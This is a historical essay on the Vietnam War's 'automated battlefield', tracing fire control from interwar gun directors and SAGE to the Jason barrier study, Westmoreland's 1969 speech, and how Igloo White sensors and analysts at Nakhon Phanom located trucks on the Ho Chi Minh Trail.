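# Automated Fire Control and the Decision to Kill in the Vietnam War

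## What was the automated battlefield?

During and after the Vietnam War, critics of the American armed forces claimed that computers were deciding who was killed. They were referring to systems that the United States used between 1966 and 1973, mostly in Laos and South Vietnam, to find and attack enemies no one could see. Sensors on the ground detected movement, computers worked out where it was heading, and radar or radio navigation guided aircraft to the spot. From 1969, when General William Westmoreland promoted the idea in a speech, people called this combination of sensors, computers and firepower the automated or electronic battlefield. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought the critics' claim to a wide readership in 1976.

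In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of a book on computers and the Cold War, the historian Edwards (1996) describes a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand that received signals from sensors in Laos and supplied coordinates to jets on night patrol. In his account, the planes' own computers steered them to the right square of the map, and the centre's computers could release the bombs while the pilot sat and watched. Usually no American saw the target. If that is right, machines did much of the work. But Edwards describes how the Americans found and hit targets, and does not say who judged that a signal came from a truck, who picked that truck over another, or who could have called off the attack. The critics' claim depends on those points.

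### The war and the trail

The communist government of North Vietnam supported insurgents in South Vietnam, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, and later sent its regular army south. The United States backed the South Vietnamese government. A demilitarised zone separated the two Vietnams, so the North moved most of its men and supplies around it, through the mountains of Laos and on through Cambodia. The Americans named this route the Ho Chi Minh Trail, after the North Vietnamese leader.

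The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of routes, run by a special transport command that North Vietnam created in 1959. At first, soldiers travelled it on foot, and porters, bicycles and oxcarts carried supplies. Trucks later did most of the hauling. By the end of 1967 the command had built almost 3,000 kilometres of road fit for vehicles, including 275 kilometres of main roads and 576 kilometres of bypasses. If a crew bombed one stretch of road, the next convoy might just take another.

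Laos was officially neutral, and neither side wanted to admit publicly that it was fighting there. This largely ruled out an American ground invasion, leaving the United States with small reconnaissance teams and air attacks. Regular bombing of the trail began in December 1964, but the main difficulty was finding targets. Much of the country lay under three layers of forest canopy, and the road crews added camouflage. Low cloud covered the region during the summer monsoon. Most of the trucks ran in the dry season, roughly October to March, when morning fog and smoke from farmers burning their fields to clear them made it hard for pilots to see. The drivers also preferred to move at night.

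American intelligence had trouble counting the traffic on the trail. Its analysts estimated that 12,675 people came down it in 1962, but the true figure was about 5,300.

Sensors seemed to offer a way around these problems. A device that detected ground vibrations worked in darkness and cloud, and it stayed beside the road after the aircraft had left. But the evidence it provided was less direct. A pilot diving on a truck had seen it, while someone reading a sensor had to infer a truck from a tremor or a noise, in a region where villagers also lived and moved about.

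### Fire control before Vietnam

The idea of joining sensors, calculation and weapons was about half a century old by then. Engineers called it fire control, which means locating and tracking a target, predicting where it will be, and aiming and timing a weapon to hit it. Gunners once did this by eye, with printed tables. From about the First World War, connected sets of machines took over more and more of the work, first in the navy, according to the encyclopedia article *Detection, Observation, and Fire Control Systems*.

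Shooting at aircraft shows best why anyone wanted a machine for the job. A shell takes time to climb, and meanwhile the plane moves. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, gives the figures for guns of the 1930s. A bomber at 5,000 feet and 100 miles an hour would travel about 750 yards while the shell was in the air. At 8,000 feet and 250 miles an hour it would travel 3,660 yards. The gunner therefore had to fire at a patch of empty sky, and the position of that patch followed from a simple sum:

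future position = present position + velocity × time of flight

To predict where a plane will be when a shell reaches it, a gunner needs the shell's time of flight, but that time depends on the position the gunner is trying to predict. The T-6 director, a mechanical computer that the Sperry Gyroscope Company built for the US Army in 1930, solved this by repeated correction. Two men followed the plane through telescopes, one for its bearing and one for its angle above the horizon, while a separate range finder supplied its height. The crew entered a guess at the time of flight. The machine used it to predict the plane's position, calculated how long a shell would take to get there, and put that improved time back into the prediction. After a few rounds, the time used and the time calculated agreed. The director then gave the guns a bearing, an elevation, and a setting for the fuze that would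 burst the shell.

All of this assumed that the plane would hold its course, speed and height, which was reasonable for a bomber lining up its bombsight but poor for almost anything else.

The T-6 needed nine men to run it, besides those at the range finder and the guns. Most of them passed a number from one part of the machine to the next by turning a handwheel until one pointer matched another. Sperry called them "manual servo-mechanisms", after the motors that could have done the same work, and insisted in its literature that they needed little skill or judgment. Mindell doubts this, because the readings were rough, a false one could jam the gears, and an operator could ignore an absurd value without being told to. This is his interpretation of the design, based partly on how hesitantly Sperry replaced the men, and not something the crews reported. It is still useful for studying Vietnam,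 where people who seemed only to pass data along may also have been filtering it.

By 1944 anti-aircraft fire required far less manual work. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built an electrical director, the M-9, and MIT's Radiation Laboratory had built a radar, the SCR-584, whose antenna turned by itself to keep a plane in the centre of its beam. Together they could track an aircraft, compute the aim and point the guns. Mindell notes that when the army tested the combination in 1942, it still needed a person to select the target and perform several other tasks.

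Its great success came against the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany launched at England in the summer of 1944. Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII* credits the automated guns on the coast with 1,286 V-1s between 17 July and 31 August, or 34 per cent of those launched in that period. The British anti-aircraft commander spoke of "a robot defense" against a robot target. But the V-1 was close to an ideal case. It flew straight and level, as the director's calculation required. It had no crew, and the gunners had little left to decide once they had identified it.

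In the next decade, SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, provided the model for joining a digital computer to radar and weapons. The US Air Force had asked MIT to improve the country's air defences after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, which led to SAGE. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed the system, quotes the 1953 plan, in which a network of radars would feed digital computers that would track aircraft, assemble a picture of the whole sky and guide weapons to the enemy. Radar reports travelled by telephone line to a direction centre, where a computer with 49,000 vacuum tubes processed them. The centre assigned fighters to the intruders and kept sending the fighters updated positions as they flew. The first of these computers went into operation in July 1958, and the whole network was in place by 1963.

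The word "semi-automatic" was accurate. Each direction centre had more than a hundred stations for human operators. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains that operators could request information about an object on the screen and use a light gun, a pointing device, to give it an identification number. According to a history of SAGE republished by Pocket, the fighter followed guidance from the ground until the target came within range of the fighter's radar. The pilot then took control, selected a weapon and fired.

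Edwards traces the electronic battlefield directly to air defence, and the two systems do have the same outline: distant sensors, a communications link, a central computer, and an aircraft sent to a computed point. Detecting and tracking targets was harder in Laos. A bomber over the Arctic is a separate object in an almost empty sky, and radar can follow it from one sweep to the next. A truck under trees can be detected only where somebody has dropped a sensor, and a bus or a herd of buffalo may set off the same sensor.

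### Six steps of an attack

An attack has at least six steps, although "the decision to kill" sounds like one event. A machine can do some of the steps while people do the rest.

| Step | What it settles | What automating it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether something is there | A sensor registers a sound, tremor or echo and reports it with nobody listening |
| Identify | What it is, and whose | A program classes the signal as a truck, a patrol or a farmer |
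| Choose | Which target to attack, when and with what | A program ranks the possible targets and assigns aircraft or guns |
| Authorise | Whether the attack may go ahead | The attack proceeds on a stored rule, without an officer's consent |
| Aim and release | Where the weapon points and when it goes | A computer steers the aircraft or gun and triggers the weapon |
| Assess | What the attack achieved | Sensors or a program produce the count of damage, which then guides the next attack |

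Some of these are easy to confuse. Detection is much simpler to automate than identification, because a sensor can measure a tremor but not whether an enemy caused it. The same officer often chooses the target and authorises the attack, but the two decisions can be made months apart. A commander who declares an area open to fire without further clearance has permitted attacks on people nobody has found yet. If a computer later supplies the coordinates, the strike may go ahead without anyone authorising it specifically, although a person gave the general permission. Whether this counts as handing the decision to a machine depends on how much the commander knew about who would be there.

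Machines took over aiming, by contrast, earlier than any other step and with the least protest. Few people thought that the M-9 had decided to shoot down a V-1. A computer that times the release of a bomb over a point an officer has picked is in much the same position, though the pilot may find it eerie. The critics' claim holds only if a machine identified the target, chose it or authorised the attack.

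### Four degrees of automation

A machine can play a larger or smaller part in any one step. It may only calculate an answer to a problem that a person sets, as the T-6 calculated a gun angle after its crew had picked a target plane. It may recommend one convoy out of six, with nothing happening until a person agrees. It may act unless a person objects, in which case much depends on how long the person has to object and whether anyone is paying attention. Or it may act alone, with nobody able to intervene.

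A weapon does not need a computer to act on its own. Landmines do so, as did the proximity fuze, a tiny radar inside an anti-aircraft shell that set off the charge when a target came near. For a single shot late in the Second World War, a man could select the plane, a director could calculate the aim and a fuze could burst the shell. It would be misleading to call the whole shot either automatic or manual.

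The line between recommending and acting is the hardest to draw, because a computer's recommendation can in effect become the decision even when an officer must approve each strike. Suppose the officer has no photograph and no observer on the spot, only the computer's output, and approves every strike it proposes. The officer could refuse, but would have nothing else to base a refusal on. Edwards writes that the sequence in Laos, from the first signal to the explosion, normally took five minutes or less, which left little time to check. To control the decision, the officer needs the power to say no, independent information, and time to use it.

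The systems that bear on the claim differ a good deal in which steps they touched:

- The McNamara Line, a barrier against infiltration that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered in 1966, part ground obstacle and part sensor field.
- Igloo White, the air-supported sensor network over the trail in Laos, with its Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, December 1967 to early 1973.
- Combat Skyspot, in which a radar and computer on the ground worked out the moment for an aircraft to release its bombs, from 1966.
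- LORAN, a long-range radio navigation system that let aircraft bomb a set of coordinates without seeing the ground, in use against the trail during the Igloo White years.
- Ground sensors in South Vietnam, which troops used together with artillery and mines, from the siege of Khe Sanh in January 1968.
- The Hamlet Evaluation System, a computerised monthly rating of how secure South Vietnam's hamlets were, from 1967.

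## Who promoted it, and what did they promise?

The automated battlefield grew out of a plan for a physical barrier. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a professor at Harvard Law School, sent a memo to John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs. Fisher did not ask for computers. He proposed to block the routes into South Vietnam with barbed wire, mines and chemicals, mostly dropped from aircraft because the terrain made it hard to build on the ground. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, explains that he wanted a barrier to check infiltration so that the government could stop bombing North Vietnam.

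That bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, had begun in March 1965, and Fisher argued that it had failed to break the North's will. Six weeks later McNaughton sent the memo on to McNamara with small changes, most of which toned it down. For example, Fisher had written of "some evidence" that the bombs had stiffened North Vietnamese resolve, but McNaughton's version contained no such evidence. McNaughton kept the main proposal, a barrier of minefields, wire, ditches and strong points running about 160 miles from the sea to the Mekong. In Laos it would lie within a controlled zone ten miles wide. The United States might then announce that the bombing would end once infiltration ended and nobody resisted the construction.

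Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, answered in April, after McNamara had found other advisers. Sharp said such a line would need seven or eight divisions, might take up to four years to become fully operational, and would pin those troops to fixed positions.

### The Jason summer study

Four academics from Harvard and MIT, George Kistiakowsky, Carl Kaysen, Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias, had offered to spend the summer working on the technical side of the war. All were experienced government advisers, and Kaysen had already discussed an electronic barrier with McNamara in December 1965. McNamara accepted the offer on 16 April. Ten days later he told McNaughton that the group should examine a "fence" across the infiltration trails, along with warning systems, night vision and defoliation. In August the scientists recommended a barrier, which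 McNamara had asked them to study.

Jason, a group of university scientists who spent part of each summer on problems for the Defense Department, did most of the work. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre the department funded, gave them administrative and technical support. Forty-seven scientists and twenty of the institute's analysts took part in 1966. They produced four reports, which were so sensitive that only two people outside McNamara's office received copies.

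In their report on bombing, the scientists found that by July 1966 Rolling Thunder had had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth hitting. Its weapons came from the Soviet Union and China, and the forces in the South needed so little from outside that a small fraction of the transport network could carry it. Intelligence analysts estimated the bombing damage at about $86 million, while the two allies had sent between $250 million and $400 million in aid in 1965 alone. The scientists doubted that heavier bombing would do better, and they saw no firm basis for judging whether any feasible level of force would make the North give up.

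This argument was awkward for their own proposal, because if the forces in the South could fight with very few supplies, a barrier would have to stop nearly all of the traffic to make much difference.

*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) described the two-part barrier the group wanted instead. The team included four physicists who later won Nobel Prizes. The part against people on foot would cover about 100 by 20 kilometres along the southern edge of the demilitarised zone and into Laos, with minefields and microphones to pick up the explosions. The part against trucks would cover about 100 by 40 kilometres of Laos, with a microphone every mile or so along each usable road.

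In an attack on the roads, a truck's noise would switch on a sensor's radio transmitter. The crew of a patrol aircraft, listening day and night, would pick up the signal and direct a strike aircraft there. The strike aircraft would drop cluster bombs, which scatter hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, because the crew would know only roughly where the truck was. On the foot trails, the designers expected to locate a marching platoon of 40 to 50 men within a patch about 1.2 kilometres long and 0.4 kilometres wide, and then bomb the whole patch.

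The components listed for this first system did not include a central computer. Men in the patrol aircraft would interpret the signals and call the strikes, so the machines would do little more than detect. The scientists wrote, however, that better equipment for processing the information would be essential later.

They dealt with identification mainly by choosing remote places. The area for the foot barrier was "virtually unpopulated", so anyone moving there was presumably an enemy. But according to the same report, the porters who carried supplies in southern Laos were usually Montagnards, highland peoples whom the North Vietnamese hired or forced into service, and no one could distinguish them from soldiers by microphone.

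Deitchman and colleagues wanted sensors to detect nearly every group that used the roads and main trails, and each strike to kill about 30 per cent of the group it hit. With the 7,000 men a month they assumed for planning, that would mean about 2,100 deaths in the first month. They presumed that the North Vietnamese would not keep accepting such losses. That presumption looks weak, since McNamara told the president in October that enemy deaths exceeded 60,000 a year and that he saw no sign that morale was about to break.

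The scientists warned that the North Vietnamese would probably find countermeasures to the first version within months. They thought that version worth installing only as the start of a barrier that engineers would keep improving. They described the contest as a technical system against "highly determined and ingenious human beings on the ground". They also expected it would be hard to tell whether the barrier worked, because the estimates of traffic were already unreliable. The barrier would cost about $800 million a year.

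Seymour Deitchman, a weapons analyst who helped design the barrier, recalled in *An Insider's Account* in 2003 that the group had told McNamara the barrier had about one chance in twenty of success. He cautioned that he might be misremembering after nearly forty years, and the report's summary gives no such odds. Still, McNamara could hardly have thought the barrier was certain to work.

### McNamara's order and the military's objections

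The scientists presented their conclusions to McNamara on 30 August, and a week later he flew to Massachusetts to question them about countermeasures. On 15 September, without waiting for the armed forces to agree, he put Army Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of developing the barrier, with a one-year deadline.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) sent their opinion two days later. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, had advised against a barrier in April, but now they agreed to it with reservations. They thought the technology could contribute a good deal and that its parts would be useful even if the whole failed. They called the deadline optimistic, and they did not want the barrier to take munitions or aircraft from other operations. Fisher had proposed the barrier as a substitute for major efforts in North or South Vietnam, and the Chiefs noted with approval that McNamara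 was not offering it as a substitute for any of them.

Sharp remained opposed. He doubted that the barrier "would impede infiltration, even initially", and feared that the troops manning it would be open to attack from both north and south. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* dismisses his case as overdrawn, but he was at least partly right about the manned section. The marines who started building it in the summer of 1967 disagreed with the idea and had to divert men they could not easily spare. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird cancelled it in March 1969. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, explains that only the electronic part went into service.

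In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in October 1966, McNamara asked for a barrier that would cost about $1 billion and take 10,000 to 20,000 troops to build and maintain. He proposed to hold the bombing of the North at its existing level of 12,000 attack flights a month and to consider ending it when the time was right for secret peace moves. He admitted that the barrier might not be fully effective at first. But he thought that even the threat of its becoming effective would help, and that the barrier would show the world that the United States only wanted to protect the South.

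McNamara was franker in a telephone call on 12 December 1966, described in a State Department *Editorial Note*. He said that most military leaders disliked static defence on principle and compared the barrier to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940. Some also feared that it would weaken the argument for bombing the North. McNamara replied that he had no winning plan to offer the president, so "we need to buy a little insurance". This case was much more modest than the one people later made for the automated battlefield.

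Starbird's organisation took a deliberately dull cover name, the Defense Communications Planning Group. In January 1967 the White House gave its project the highest national priority for spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) quotes a member who joked that if the group had asked the army for 10,000 chocolate cream pies, they would have arrived by noon the next day. The group also considered using pigeons to carry explosives onto trucks, but the birds could not tell communist trucks from others. It put more effort into sensors, ways to drop them, and equipment to monitor and process their signals, all of which needed more development than the scientists had expected.

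Starbird worked within the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief of research. John Foster, who held that post by the summer of 1966, sat in when the scientists discussed the barrier with McNamara, and travelled with him to Vietnam that October. Foster also persuaded Deitchman to return to the Pentagon and manage research for the war in Southeast Asia. Leonard Sullivan, another official in the office, was partly responsible for developing new technology against infiltration and was among those who briefed the Jason team about the trail. So some of the people who briefed the scientists had a professional interest in a technical solution. But the team also heard from intelligence analysts, the ambassador to Laos and officers who had served in the field, and it reported how often they contradicted one another.

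### From sceptic to advocate

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, was initially unenthusiastic about the barrier. In his memoirs, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical". He argued that no fence would be foolproof unless soldiers covered it with fire, which might tie down a battalion every mile or so.

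He wrote this after the war, when the barrier had few supporters, and he may have exaggerated his early doubts. In the December 1966 call, McNamara told the president that Westmoreland "would like to do it" if he received extra troops, and named him as a possible exception to the general opposition. Westmoreland seems to have had doubts about the fence and been reluctant to supply the men for it from his own forces.

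He became more interested when commanders could use the sensors without the fence. In January 1968, North Vietnamese troops besieged the marine base at Khe Sanh, near the western end of the planned barrier. The Americans used sensors intended for the barrier to locate the besiegers for artillery and aircraft, and even the marines judged them very effective. Deitchman recalled that he had earlier carried messages from McNamara to Westmoreland about the use of the barrier, and that the artillery officer at Khe Sanh already knew the scheme from a visit to the scientists in California.

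This use of sensors removed Westmoreland's main objection, which was that a fence needed troops along its whole length. With sensors, a commander could learn where to send the troops and shells he already had. Westmoreland changed his mind less than it seems, because he went on to promote this use of sensors rather than McNamara's barrier.

### The speech of October 1969

Westmoreland, by then the army's chief of staff, spoke on 14 October 1969 to the Association of the US Army, a body of the army's supporters, many of them from industry. The Congressional Record printed the speech two days later as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. He began by complaining that his army in Vietnam had plenty of firepower and, thanks to helicopters, plenty of mobility, but could not find the enemy. He said it was "not quite a giant without eyes", though the comparison had some truth in it. Commanders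 had used more and more of their infantry just to search.

He said that sensors had begun to change this. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering had urged scientists to develop a new family of sensors for the infiltration routes, and in 1967, after successful tests, the army had planned to use them "throughout the battlefield". From this he forecast that in future wars, forces would locate, track and target the enemy almost at once, using "data links, computer assisted intelligence evaluation, and automated fire control". Surveillance would continue around the clock, and the first shot would be nearly certain to kill. If industry and the army worked together, he said, "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield".

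Westmoreland offered little support for his ten-year forecast. He pointed to hundreds of devices that the army had or was developing, but it still lacked the system he was predicting, which would join them together. He also compared the sensors with the first tanks and helicopters, whose value only a few visionaries had seen. He admitted that the infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam and that some people would find his forecast unrealistic.

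Westmoreland's speech is ambiguous about who would decide to kill. He foresaw battlefields on which "we can destroy anything we locate". Taken literally, this goes from detection to firing without anyone asking what the target is or whether to attack it. But in his summary he described a system that "materially assists the tactical commander in making sound and timely decisions", which suggests that machines would inform the decision and an officer would make it.

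The two statements are compatible only if the commander can check the machines' data and has time to do so. Westmoreland wanted almost no delay between finding a target and firing on it. He also expected to need fewer soldiers near the enemy, which would leave fewer people whose reports might differ from the sensor data.

In his best-known phrase, he was confident that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine", and he compared the savings in manpower with those in a factory. In context, he was mainly thinking of replacing infantrymen sent out to search for the enemy or hold him in place, though critics could easily take the phrase as a wish to hand over command. He also hoped to do without some of the supply organisation. He still wanted mobile troops to trap the enemy and skilled soldiers to fight. But a soldier who goes to look for the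 enemy also sees who is there, and nothing in the speech explains how a machine would do that.

To turn the forecast into equipment, the army appointed a general to coordinate its work on surveillance, target acquisition and night observation, and set up a test facility at Fort Hood, Texas, to be run by Major General Jack Norton. His staff would try out new devices together with new kinds of units and new tactics, since a sensor was of little use until someone had decided who should receive its signal and what they should do next. These tests could show whether the parts worked together, but much less about an opponent who moved the sensors or fed them false signals. Nalty's history opens with a warning that what succeeds brilliantly in tests may fail in combat.

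Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona thought the new technology might prove one of the greatest steps in warfare since gunpowder. In 1971 an Air Force officer told Armed Forces Journal that the Americans had wired the Ho Chi Minh Trail "like a drugstore pinball machine" and plugged it in every night. The enemy used to have darkness and trees to hide him, the officer said, but "now he has nothing". In February of that year, Brigadier General William Evans, who handled sensor matters for the Air Force, was more careful. He told reporters that ground sensors could not fix the position of each truck, so aircraft bombed the zone where the trucks were likely to be.

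### What the promoters wanted

The wish to stop the bombing is the best-documented motive at the start. Fisher stated it outright. Deitchman recalled that the seemingly endless bombing troubled the Jason scientists too, and that they hoped to help the country find a way out. The Cambridge group's draft proposal of April 1966 reads differently. It opens with the question of whether technology could "contribute substantially to the achievement of the nation's objectives in Vietnam", as quoted in the blog post *Columbia University's IDA Jason Project 1960s Work* (bfeldman68, 2008). The scientists may simply have been using language that the Pentagon would accept. They may also have wanted both things, since a working barrier would have helped to win the war as well as to limit it. Weizenbaum later judged them harshly for their part in it.

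The barrier relied on bombing, even if its designers hoped for a gentler alternative. Their plan called for 500 strike flights and 10,000 cluster bombs a month. When the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, it increased its attacks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, using the new sensors to help find targets.

The evidence that the promoters were after contracts is weaker. According to a book on Westmoreland's libel suit against the television network CBS, quoted by bfeldman68 (2018), the Jasons pushed for follow-on work and suggested that the Institute for Defense Analyses manage it. That would have been an obvious conflict of interest. But McNamara chose Starbird to manage the project, and the Jasons stressed how soon the enemy might defeat it, which advisers trying to sell it would hardly do. Westmoreland's speech fits the charge better, because he praised cooperation between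 the military, industry and universities and told an audience with a stake in it that the army needed industry's help. Even so, his complaint about searching for the enemy with infantry came from experience, and he would have had reason to make it to any audience.

Saving American lives and manpower appealed to almost everyone involved. The Jason group preferred an air-supported barrier to a manned fence partly because a fence would expose more American troops and cause more casualties. By the time of Westmoreland's speech, the United States had begun to withdraw its ground forces, so it was easy to welcome a promise to do more with fewer soldiers.

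But taking people out of danger also removed observers. When the scientists wrote their report, American operations near the Laotian border already used small ground teams to watch for the enemy and confirm targets, apparently with some success. Deitchman and colleagues considered extending this to the whole zone, but concluded that friendly teams could not work in an area while it was full of air-dropped mines. They proposed self-disarming mines for the roads, so that observers could still go in, but chose the minefield for the foot trails and relied on microphones there.

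## How did the sensor network on the Ho Chi Minh Trail find its targets?

When the Air Force began operating the network in Laos on 1 December 1967, its aircraft relayed the sensors' signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, where a computer sorted them and officers decided what they meant. The Jason scientists had expected the crew of a patrol aircraft to interpret the signals and call in strikes.

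The fullest accounts come from Project CHECO, an Air Force programme that wrote secret histories of operations during the war. Gatlin (1968), in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, described the centre in March 1968, when he spent several days there and flew a night mission on a relay aircraft. Caine (1970), in *Igloo White, July 1968*, covered the period up to the end of 1969. Both men were Air Force officers writing about an Air Force project, so their criticism of it is probably more reliable than their praise.

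The network was supposed to detect people as well as trucks. The part aimed at people on foot began operating on 20 January 1968, but the Air Force almost at once diverted it to the defence of Khe Sanh and then suspended it in Laos for lack of resources. After that, the Air Force used the network in Laos almost entirely to detect trucks.

### What a sensor sent

Most of the sensors were seismic. The standard model was a dart that buried itself in the soil up to its antenna, which looked like a small plant. When something shook the ground hard enough, the dart transmitted a radio code that identified the sensor but not the cause of the tremor.

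Acoustic sensors were microphones with transmitters, adapted from the buoys the Navy used to listen for submarines. Some hung by their parachutes in the treetops and others stuck in the ground. A noise switched the early ones on for eleven seconds, during which Gatlin heard voices, gunfire, bombs and sometimes the relay aircraft itself. Their range was about three times that of the seismic sensors. But they picked up sound from every direction, and Nalty notes that a listener who did not know the local roads might not be able to tell where it came from.

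The first generation of sensors, known as Phase I, used 31 radio channels with 27 codes on each, so at most 837 sensors could operate at once. The sensors could not be switched off. One microphone that should have lasted ten days kept transmitting for 55, and nobody could give its code to another sensor until it stopped.

From October 1968 the Air Force added Phase II sensors, which operators could control by radio. They could set a sensor to report at once, or to count its activations and send the total later. The most useful model combined a seismic detector with a microphone. If it reported a tremor, someone at Nakhon Phanom could turn on the microphone and listen for an engine to check the signal before anyone acted on it.

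Phase III sensors had replaced both earlier types by February 1971. Caine gives the theoretical maximum number of these sensors as 20,480, but the computer could handle only slightly more than 2,000. The lower figure agrees with *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of Project CHECO's *Igloo White, January 1970*, which lists 32 channels with 64 codes each, or 2,048 in all.

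The Air Force also tried a sensor that detected the electrical noise of a petrol engine's ignition. It could not detect diesels. In a 1971 test, about 80 per cent of its reports matched those of sensors already in place, and weather and lightning accounted for most of the false ones. The sensor was mainly useful for telling listeners when to turn on their microphones. When they turned on microphones at random in suspected truck parks, they heard trucks 6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when an ignition sensor had gone off nearby.

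### Laying a string

A single sensor could not show which way a truck was going, so the Air Force dropped sensors along roads in strings, usually of three to six. A committee of operations, intelligence and technical officers at Nakhon Phanom met every day to decide where the strings should go. The American ambassador to Laos had to approve each string. In March 1968 his answer took three or four days on average, though one request had been waiting for more than two weeks.

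As in the Jason plan, where the sensors were placed largely determined whose trucks the network would find. An unnamed American spokesman, whom Gatlin quotes from the *Bangkok World*, said the sensors were in areas with no friendly troops so that they would not lead to air raids on Laotian soldiers, but he did not mention Laotian civilians.

Slow Navy patrol planes dropped the first sensors, often far from where they were meant to land. Over the truck routes, their fortnightly average error along the line of flight ranged from 262 to 715 metres. By late March 1968 the squadron had lost three of its twelve aircraft in combat. Helicopter crews, who threw sensors out of the side door by hand, were more accurate but could work only where there was little ground fire.

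F-4 fighters took over during 1968. The pilot flew straight and level at 550 knots, between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, using LORAN to find the starting point. He released the first sensor, and a timer released the rest. At each release a camera photographed the ground from horizon to horizon. Staff at Nakhon Phanom matched the photographs to a map, allowed for each sensor's fall, and calculated where it had landed to within about 40 to 60 metres. The camera needed daylight, so the crews could not drop sensors at night, when most of the trucks moved.

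The staff needed accurate sensor positions because they worked out a truck's speed from the distance between sensors. If an analyst thought two sensors were 500 metres apart when the true distance was 600, his speed estimate would be about a sixth too low, and any prediction based on it would be wrong too.

Keeping the strings of sensors working took constant effort. By 23 March 1968 aircraft had dropped 886 sensors along the truck routes in central Laos, of which 177 still worked. The sensors were cheap by military standards, and the ordinary seismic model cost $619 in 1972. But in April 1971 the strings reached only 3.5 per cent of the roads in Laos that a vehicle could use, according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*.

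### The relay aircraft

The next link was an EC-121, a four-engined aircraft with a crew of 15 to 22, circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet. It could pick up signals from sensors as far as 43 nautical miles away with about 90 per cent accuracy. Its equipment normally relayed them automatically to the centre at Nakhon Phanom. The crew could also listen to the microphones and interpret the signals themselves, and had to do so when their orbit was too far from the centre for an automatic relay.

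The Air Force hoped to replace the crew with a drone, to save money and because a single missile could kill so many trained people. It converted small Beechcraft planes but always kept a pilot aboard because the radio control was unreliable. Nalty quotes a navigator who remembered these pilots walking out to the aircraft with a blanket, a gallon of coffee and *War and Peace*. The engines kept failing, and several planes crashed. In 1971 the Air Force removed the remote-control equipment and turned to C-130 transports for much of the relay work.

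In its first months, the system lost 40 to 60 per cent of its data before it could reach an analyst. Other radio transmissions interfered with the sensors' signals, equipment on the aircraft broke down, and stray activations sometimes overloaded the computer. Some apparently quiet periods in 1968 turned out to be caused by American aircraft jamming enemy radar to protect bombers. By early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 per cent, but an analyst who saw no signal still could not assume that the road was empty.

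### Reading the printout

At Nakhon Phanom, equipment separated the codes from the sound. The codes went straight into an IBM 360/65, a large commercial computer. The centre had two, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *U.S. Sensor Technology in the Vietnam War* (2019). The sound went to audio specialists, who listened to it, examined its frequencies and typed their judgement into the computer.

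Every five minutes the computer printed a sheet called CONFIRM, which showed what each sensor had done in each of the last 40 minutes. A number from one to six showed how many times the sensor had activated in that minute. A specialist who identified a sound replaced the number with a letter: A for aircraft, T for truck or V for voices.

The following extract is invented but follows the layout Caine describes. Four sensors lie 570 metres apart along a road, with sensor A furthest south.

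| Time | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Sensor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:10 | – | – | – | – |
| 21:11 | 4 | – | – | 1 |
| 21:12 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 21:13 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| 21:14 | – | 6 | – | – |
| 21:15 | – | 3 | 4 | – |
| 21:16 | – | – | T | – |
| 21:17 | – | – | 3 | – |
| 21:18 | – | – | – | – |

The activity starts at A, reaches B two minutes later and C two minutes after that, so something is moving north. Its speed follows from the spacing:

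speed = distance between sensors ÷ time between their first activations = 570 metres ÷ 2 minutes = 285 metres a minute, or about 17 kilometres an hour

Each sensor stays active for about three minutes. At that speed the vehicles travel about 855 metres in three minutes, which is the length of the column plus the stretch of road within the sensor's range. To estimate the number of trucks, the analyst has to assume the distance between them and know how sensitive that sensor is. The T shows that a listener heard a truck at C.

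The single activation at D came too early for this column, so perhaps an animal caused it. The trucks should have set D off at about 21:17, but the sheet shows no activation then. The sheet alone doesn't show whether the trucks stopped or turned off the road before reaching D, the sensor failed, or the relay lost the signal.

Gatlin gives a similar example, in which an officer calculated that a movement was heading north at 17 kilometres an hour and estimated that it was five trucks. Most of these officers were lieutenants. They sat at four tables in eight-hour shifts, day and night, and an airman gave each of them a new printout every five minutes. Their title changed from target assessment officer to ground surveillance monitor in November 1969. By then they also had a screen that the computer updated every minute.

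### False alarms

Real printouts were much messier than the example. Thunderstorms, animals, gunfire and exploding bombs all set off sensors, and some sensors went off repeatedly for no reason. On a busy night the officers struggled to pick out the trucks. It helped to know the road, the weather and how each sensor tended to behave. The computer lacked this local knowledge, which Caine thought made the monitors' readings more trustworthy.

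The officers told Gatlin that they badly needed to hear whether they had been right, but they seldom did. In January 1968 the centre reported more than 1,200 suspected truck movements in central Laos, and pilots confirmed 79 of them, a little over 6 per cent. The rest were not necessarily false alarms. In 328 cases other strikes were already in progress, in 155 the weather was too bad, and in 138 nobody was free to look. Another 374 are listed as "no visual contact", which could mean that there were no trucks or that they were under the trees by the time an aircraft arrived.

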